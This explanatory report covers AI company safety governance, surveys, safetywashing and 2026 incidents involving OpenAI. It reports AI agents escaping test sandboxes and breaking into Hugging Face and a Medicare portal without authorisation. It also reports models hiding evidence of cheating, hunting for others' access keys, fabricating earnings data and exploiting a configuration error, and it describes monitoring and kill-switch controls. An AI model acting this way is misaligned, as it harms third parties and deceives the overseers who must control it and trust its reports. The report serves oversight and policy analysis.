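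In section 8.4 of the textbook, on corporate governance, Hendrycks describes how a company's legal form, ownership, board and auditors can affect safety. Some of the options would address the CRO's lack of power. For instance, a company's bylaws could let the board veto the release of a model, and the board can replace the chief executive. A company can also register as a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Section 8.4 does not require evidence of safety before training, but Hendrycks suggests in the next section that technical standards could cover the assessment of training plans.

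### After an incident, and against theft

A response plan sets out who will do what if attackers break in or an AI system behaves destructively, so that confusion and delay do not turn a small incident into a large one. The company in the story responded quickly to the attack on the bank, but it fixed only the symptom. A plan would have helped if it had also required the company to find out why its safeguards failed before training another model. Hendrycks and colleagues do not list this requirement among a plan's usual contents, but it fits their wider advice to learn from near misses.

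Prevention matters more for theft, because no plan can recover weights once thieves have copied them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that security should match the value and danger of what a company holds. Because attackers may include states, AI companies may eventually need security at least as good as that of the best government agencies. The researchers recommend outside security audits, expert staff, careful screening of job applicants and cooperation with the US government's cybersecurity agency. Even perfect security would have made no difference in the story, because the terrorists did not need to steal the model.

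### What experts thought in 2023

Most of these ideas were already popular among specialists when the overview appeared. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts in April and May 2023 to rate 50 statements about what AI companies should do. Of these, 51 replied, about half of them from AI companies. The table gives the results for practices that overlap with the overview's list.

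| Practice | Agreed somewhat or strongly | Agreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 98% | 82% |
| Risk assessment before training | 94% | 78% |
| Staged release | 92% | 49% |
| Internal review before publishing research | 98% | 75% |
| Chief risk officer | 79% | 50% |
| Internal audit | 86% | 51% |
| Response plan for security incidents | 97% | 79% |
| Security that eventually matches intelligence agencies | 88% | 59% |
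| A significant share of staff working on safety | 96% | 73% |

Support was lowest for the CRO and internal audit, the two roles most likely to check the executives' power. For the CRO, at least, this probably reflects unfamiliarity more than opposition, since about a tenth of respondents answered "I don't know" and only one disagreed. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. For example, an expert could support having a CRO without wanting that person to be able to block a launch. The sample also leaned toward people who already worked on AGI safety and governance, and the researchers suggested that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation.

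### Safety relative to capabilities

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a company's safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities, meaning broad abilities such as reasoning, planning and writing code. A more capable model often makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage when someone misuses it or it escapes control.

Suppose a new model lets through 6% of dangerous requests, compared with 10% for the old one, but each request that gets through does twice as much harm. Expected harm has risen by a fifth, because 6% times two is 12%, but a company that measured only the share of requests blocked would see an improvement.

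The overview's example is the common practice of training models to give answers that users prefer. This reduces toxic language, which looks like a gain in safety, but users also prefer smarter assistants, so the training makes models more capable too. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to measure each technique's effect on both safety and capabilities instead of relying on intuition. In the textbook, Hendrycks points to years of research that did separate the two, making image-recognition systems harder to fool without making them more accurate overall.

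Safetywashing is the overview's term for exaggerating a commitment to safety or the effectiveness of safety work. A company might advertise its commitment while assigning very few researchers to safety. It might also claim that an AI system adheres more closely to human values because it reasons better, on the grounds that people like correct reasoning.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how much room there is for the second kind. Hendrycks is one of the authors, so the study develops the overview's argument more than it independently tests it. For language models, the method has three steps:

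1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's result on it became its capabilities score.
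3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety test, and calculate how closely the rankings agree. A correlation of 100% means that they are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

Ren and colleagues calculated how strongly capabilities correlate with scores on two tests that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two alignment tests behaved much like extra tests of capability. A company could raise its scores on these tests by training a larger model and then announce progress on alignment.

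This finding is narrower than the word "alignment" suggests. Both tests measure which answers people like, and neither measures deception or power-seeking. The models also ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which tends to produce high correlations. The same tests might be more informative about models of similar ability. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not make a safety test good. They recommend that test designers report the correlation, which would at least make this kind of safetywashing easier to spot.

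Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that companies devote a large share of their research to safety, "say, at least 30 percent of research scientists", and add that the share may have to grow as AI becomes more powerful. They cite a count of fifty papers on general AI capabilities for every paper on safety. This ratio suggests that safety research is neglected, but it doesn't justify 30% in particular.

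Whether a company meets the target also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. A company might have 100 research scientists, of whom 10 look for signs of deception in models and 25 train its chatbot to give answers that users prefer. If only the first group counts, the company's share is 10%, far short of the target. If both groups count, the share is 35%, and the company meets the target without changing anyone's work.

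## Have AI companies adopted these practices?

By December 2026, AI companies had more readily adopted practices that produce information about risk than practices that limit how executives can use that information. Testing, monitoring and published policies had become common, but few companies' policies described a chief risk officer or internal auditors. Most of the evidence about companies' conduct concerns OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, but this does not show that its rivals are safer.

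### Promises on paper

After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and handle severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research group SaferAI, scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

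The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best performer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the typical company's shortfall is therefore in measures that at least one competitor has already promised.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
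| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Most of the internal measures that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recommend for companies fall under governance and require little new science. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Microsoft and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

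Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing drastic steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risks relative to their competitors' risks. If every company did that, they could all lower their standards without any appearing to fall behind.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns responsibilities clearly, as the overview advises. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Clear responsibilities do not solve the whole problem, however, because leaders can still overrule the advisers, much as the risk officer is overruled in Hendrycks's story.

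The SaferAI scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the study, so a company that organizes safety in another sensible way could lose points.

Anthropic revised its framework in 2026, so its 34% applies to an older version. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework on May 28 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August it began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

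The May document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is an improvement in some respects. OpenAI promises to review it every year and to publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days. SaferAI had complained that companies were weakening their commitments without explaining why. But the framework mentions neither a chief risk officer nor an internal audit team that reports to the board. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, and the company says only that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts.

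### OpenAI's agents and its response plan

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack it.

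Two months earlier, OpenAI had written in its new framework that it ran models in isolated computing environments (sandboxes) that restricted outgoing connections by default. This safeguard failed, even though the promise was specific and sensible. The tests also resembled the "gain-of-function" research that "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" raises concerns about.

People disagree about how much OpenAI was to blame. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on the company's alignment team, said the models had improved faster than expected, but conceded that there were "also things internally that we can change and improve". Rapid progress explains why the models found a way out of the test environment, but the company chose to test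 them there with reduced safeguards.

An earlier breach is a better test of OpenAI's response plan. In June, one of its agents got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

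OpenAI already had a written plan for staff to judge how serious an incident was, contain it and find the root cause. They would also check whether the law required them to report it and whether they should contact anyone else. Either the company took a long time to recognize the breach, or it knew and did not promptly tell the victim. A good response plan has to cover both detection and reporting.

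In September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for telling the public about such incidents. Any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. However, Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen into this group, so the deadlines may not apply to the cases that outsiders most need to know about. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, which would help if it did so routinely.

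The company used the new procedure to disclose six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, models in training left instructions telling their future selves to hide evidence of cheating. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then invented earnings data when it could not get the real figures. Publishing such cases is close to what high-reliability organizations do with near misses. Other developers can learn from the disclosures, though an 11-month delay makes the lessons less useful.

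### Who can object?

The overview's story includes a non-disparagement agreement. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a similar agreement, promising never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and should not have had a provision for doing so. The company then dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

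In February 2026, safety researchers publicly resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic and warned of risks, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Under the old agreement, OpenAI's employees could have lost a lot of money for speaking out. Resignations are still a poor substitute for an internal check, because the company loses the people most willing to object.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had at the end of July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in other teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

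In both accounts, specialists are in charge of separate risks, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a team. The division could still matter, because a model that is good at both hacking and evading oversight may be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude alone. Someone has to consider the two risks together, and OpenAI says that person is Jain. It is unclear from OpenAI's reply whether the head of safety has enough authority to stop a project.

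Two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with outside evaluators, the company fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch presented the firings as evidence against self-regulation in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

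OpenAI said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

The public statements are not enough to show who is right. Koch and the other two writers are committed critics who have worked inside an AI company or help whistleblowers. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, they may discourage other employees from speaking openly. An outside evaluator depends on staff to answer awkward questions, and staff are less likely to answer if they cannot tell which answers might get them fired. A company that wants useful evaluations should give its staff written rules on what they may share.

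### Safeguards that cost something

OpenAI gave its fullest answer to the criticism on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes layers of defense at three stages: research, employee use, and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of models test the barriers by trying to break through them. Monitors track everything that the most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Staff can also halt a job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. Output from these models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable, which is the kind of fail-safe Hendrycks recommends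 in the textbook. OpenAI had no such fail-safe in the accident with the reversed reward.

The company has also accepted delays. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that uses rewards. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after monitors caught one using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. These delays are stronger evidence of a safety culture than any framework, because the company gave up time while racing its rivals.

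OpenAI has moved toward the overview's strictest proposal, that developers provide positive evidence of safety before they train a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier training run continues. It described its guidelines as early and said that full safety cases, meaning structured arguments backed by evidence, were still an aspiration.

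The layers may share a weakness, though, because a monitoring model may have the same blind spots as the model it watches. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The descriptions of the new safeguards also come from OpenAI itself, so an independent check would be very valuable.

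### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. As passed in 2025, it protects employees who report catastrophic risks, requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to the state.

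The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Unless the state also sets minimum requirements for what companies must promise, the fine gives them an incentive to be vague, because a promise to "consider" pausing training is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause at a defined level of risk.

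The European Union goes further in addressing how companies are run. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice and giving regulators a framework that meets set criteria. Signatories also agree to assign responsibility for managing risk, fund that work, and promote a healthy risk culture. OpenAI has given oversight for European purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Regulators can easily confirm that such a board exists, but they would need meeting minutes and interviews to find out whether it ever overrules anyone.

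California has also used older law against OpenAI. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company for public nuisance and unfair competition, asking for damages and a court order against risky testing. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. In its complaint, the state blames an internal culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

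The state is making the overview's argument about organizational risk in court but has yet to prove it. A lawsuit can compel a company to produce records that researchers would not normally see, but according to Johnson, the state complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

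### The White House deadlines and the missing standard for auditors

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In December, the six companies that signed the September accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
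- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

This could be a real change for companies that had described no such checks in their frameworks. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to run a narrow test on one model.

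*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more demanding standard. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes decisions about safety. They would see private records and interview staff. To protect their independence, they would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Companies also could not seek out a lenient auditor.

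The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach level 2 soon, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company says. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

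A Level 2 audit would have been useful after the Medicare breach, because an auditor with access to messages and staff could have established when someone at OpenAI first knew of the breach and who decided what to do next. Tests of the model would not reveal either. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to return after serious incidents and withdraw conclusions that no longer hold, because an assessment can become misleading within days. Several of the researchers work for organizations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits, although the rules on independence they propose would also apply to those organizations.

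### Can companies do this without enforcement?

There is a reasonable case for letting companies lead on safety. They understand their models better than regulators do, and they can change a safeguard in days. An inspector cannot order engineers to have a questioning attitude. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are planning their own standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Agreed standards could ease the fear that careful companies will fall behind less careful competitors.

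OpenAI's training pauses are the best evidence for this view, since no law appears to have forced them, but they came after the Hugging Face attack made the company's methods a public issue. OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and Koch and the other two critics say it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Companies may willingly fix problems once others know about them and still be slow to disclose them.

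In its policy proposals, OpenAI calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements and to support independent assessments. Kroll and colleagues also want firms to face outside pressure.

The record of 2026 supports enforcement, at least for disclosure and audits, where a company's interest in secrecy conflicts most directly with the public's interest in knowing. It doesn't support any particular law, and badly designed rules could lead to vaguer frameworks and auditors who check only paperwork. An enforceable deadline for telling victims about a breach would be a modest first step. It would have applied to the Australian case, and legislators could write it without first agreeing on what a good safety culture is.
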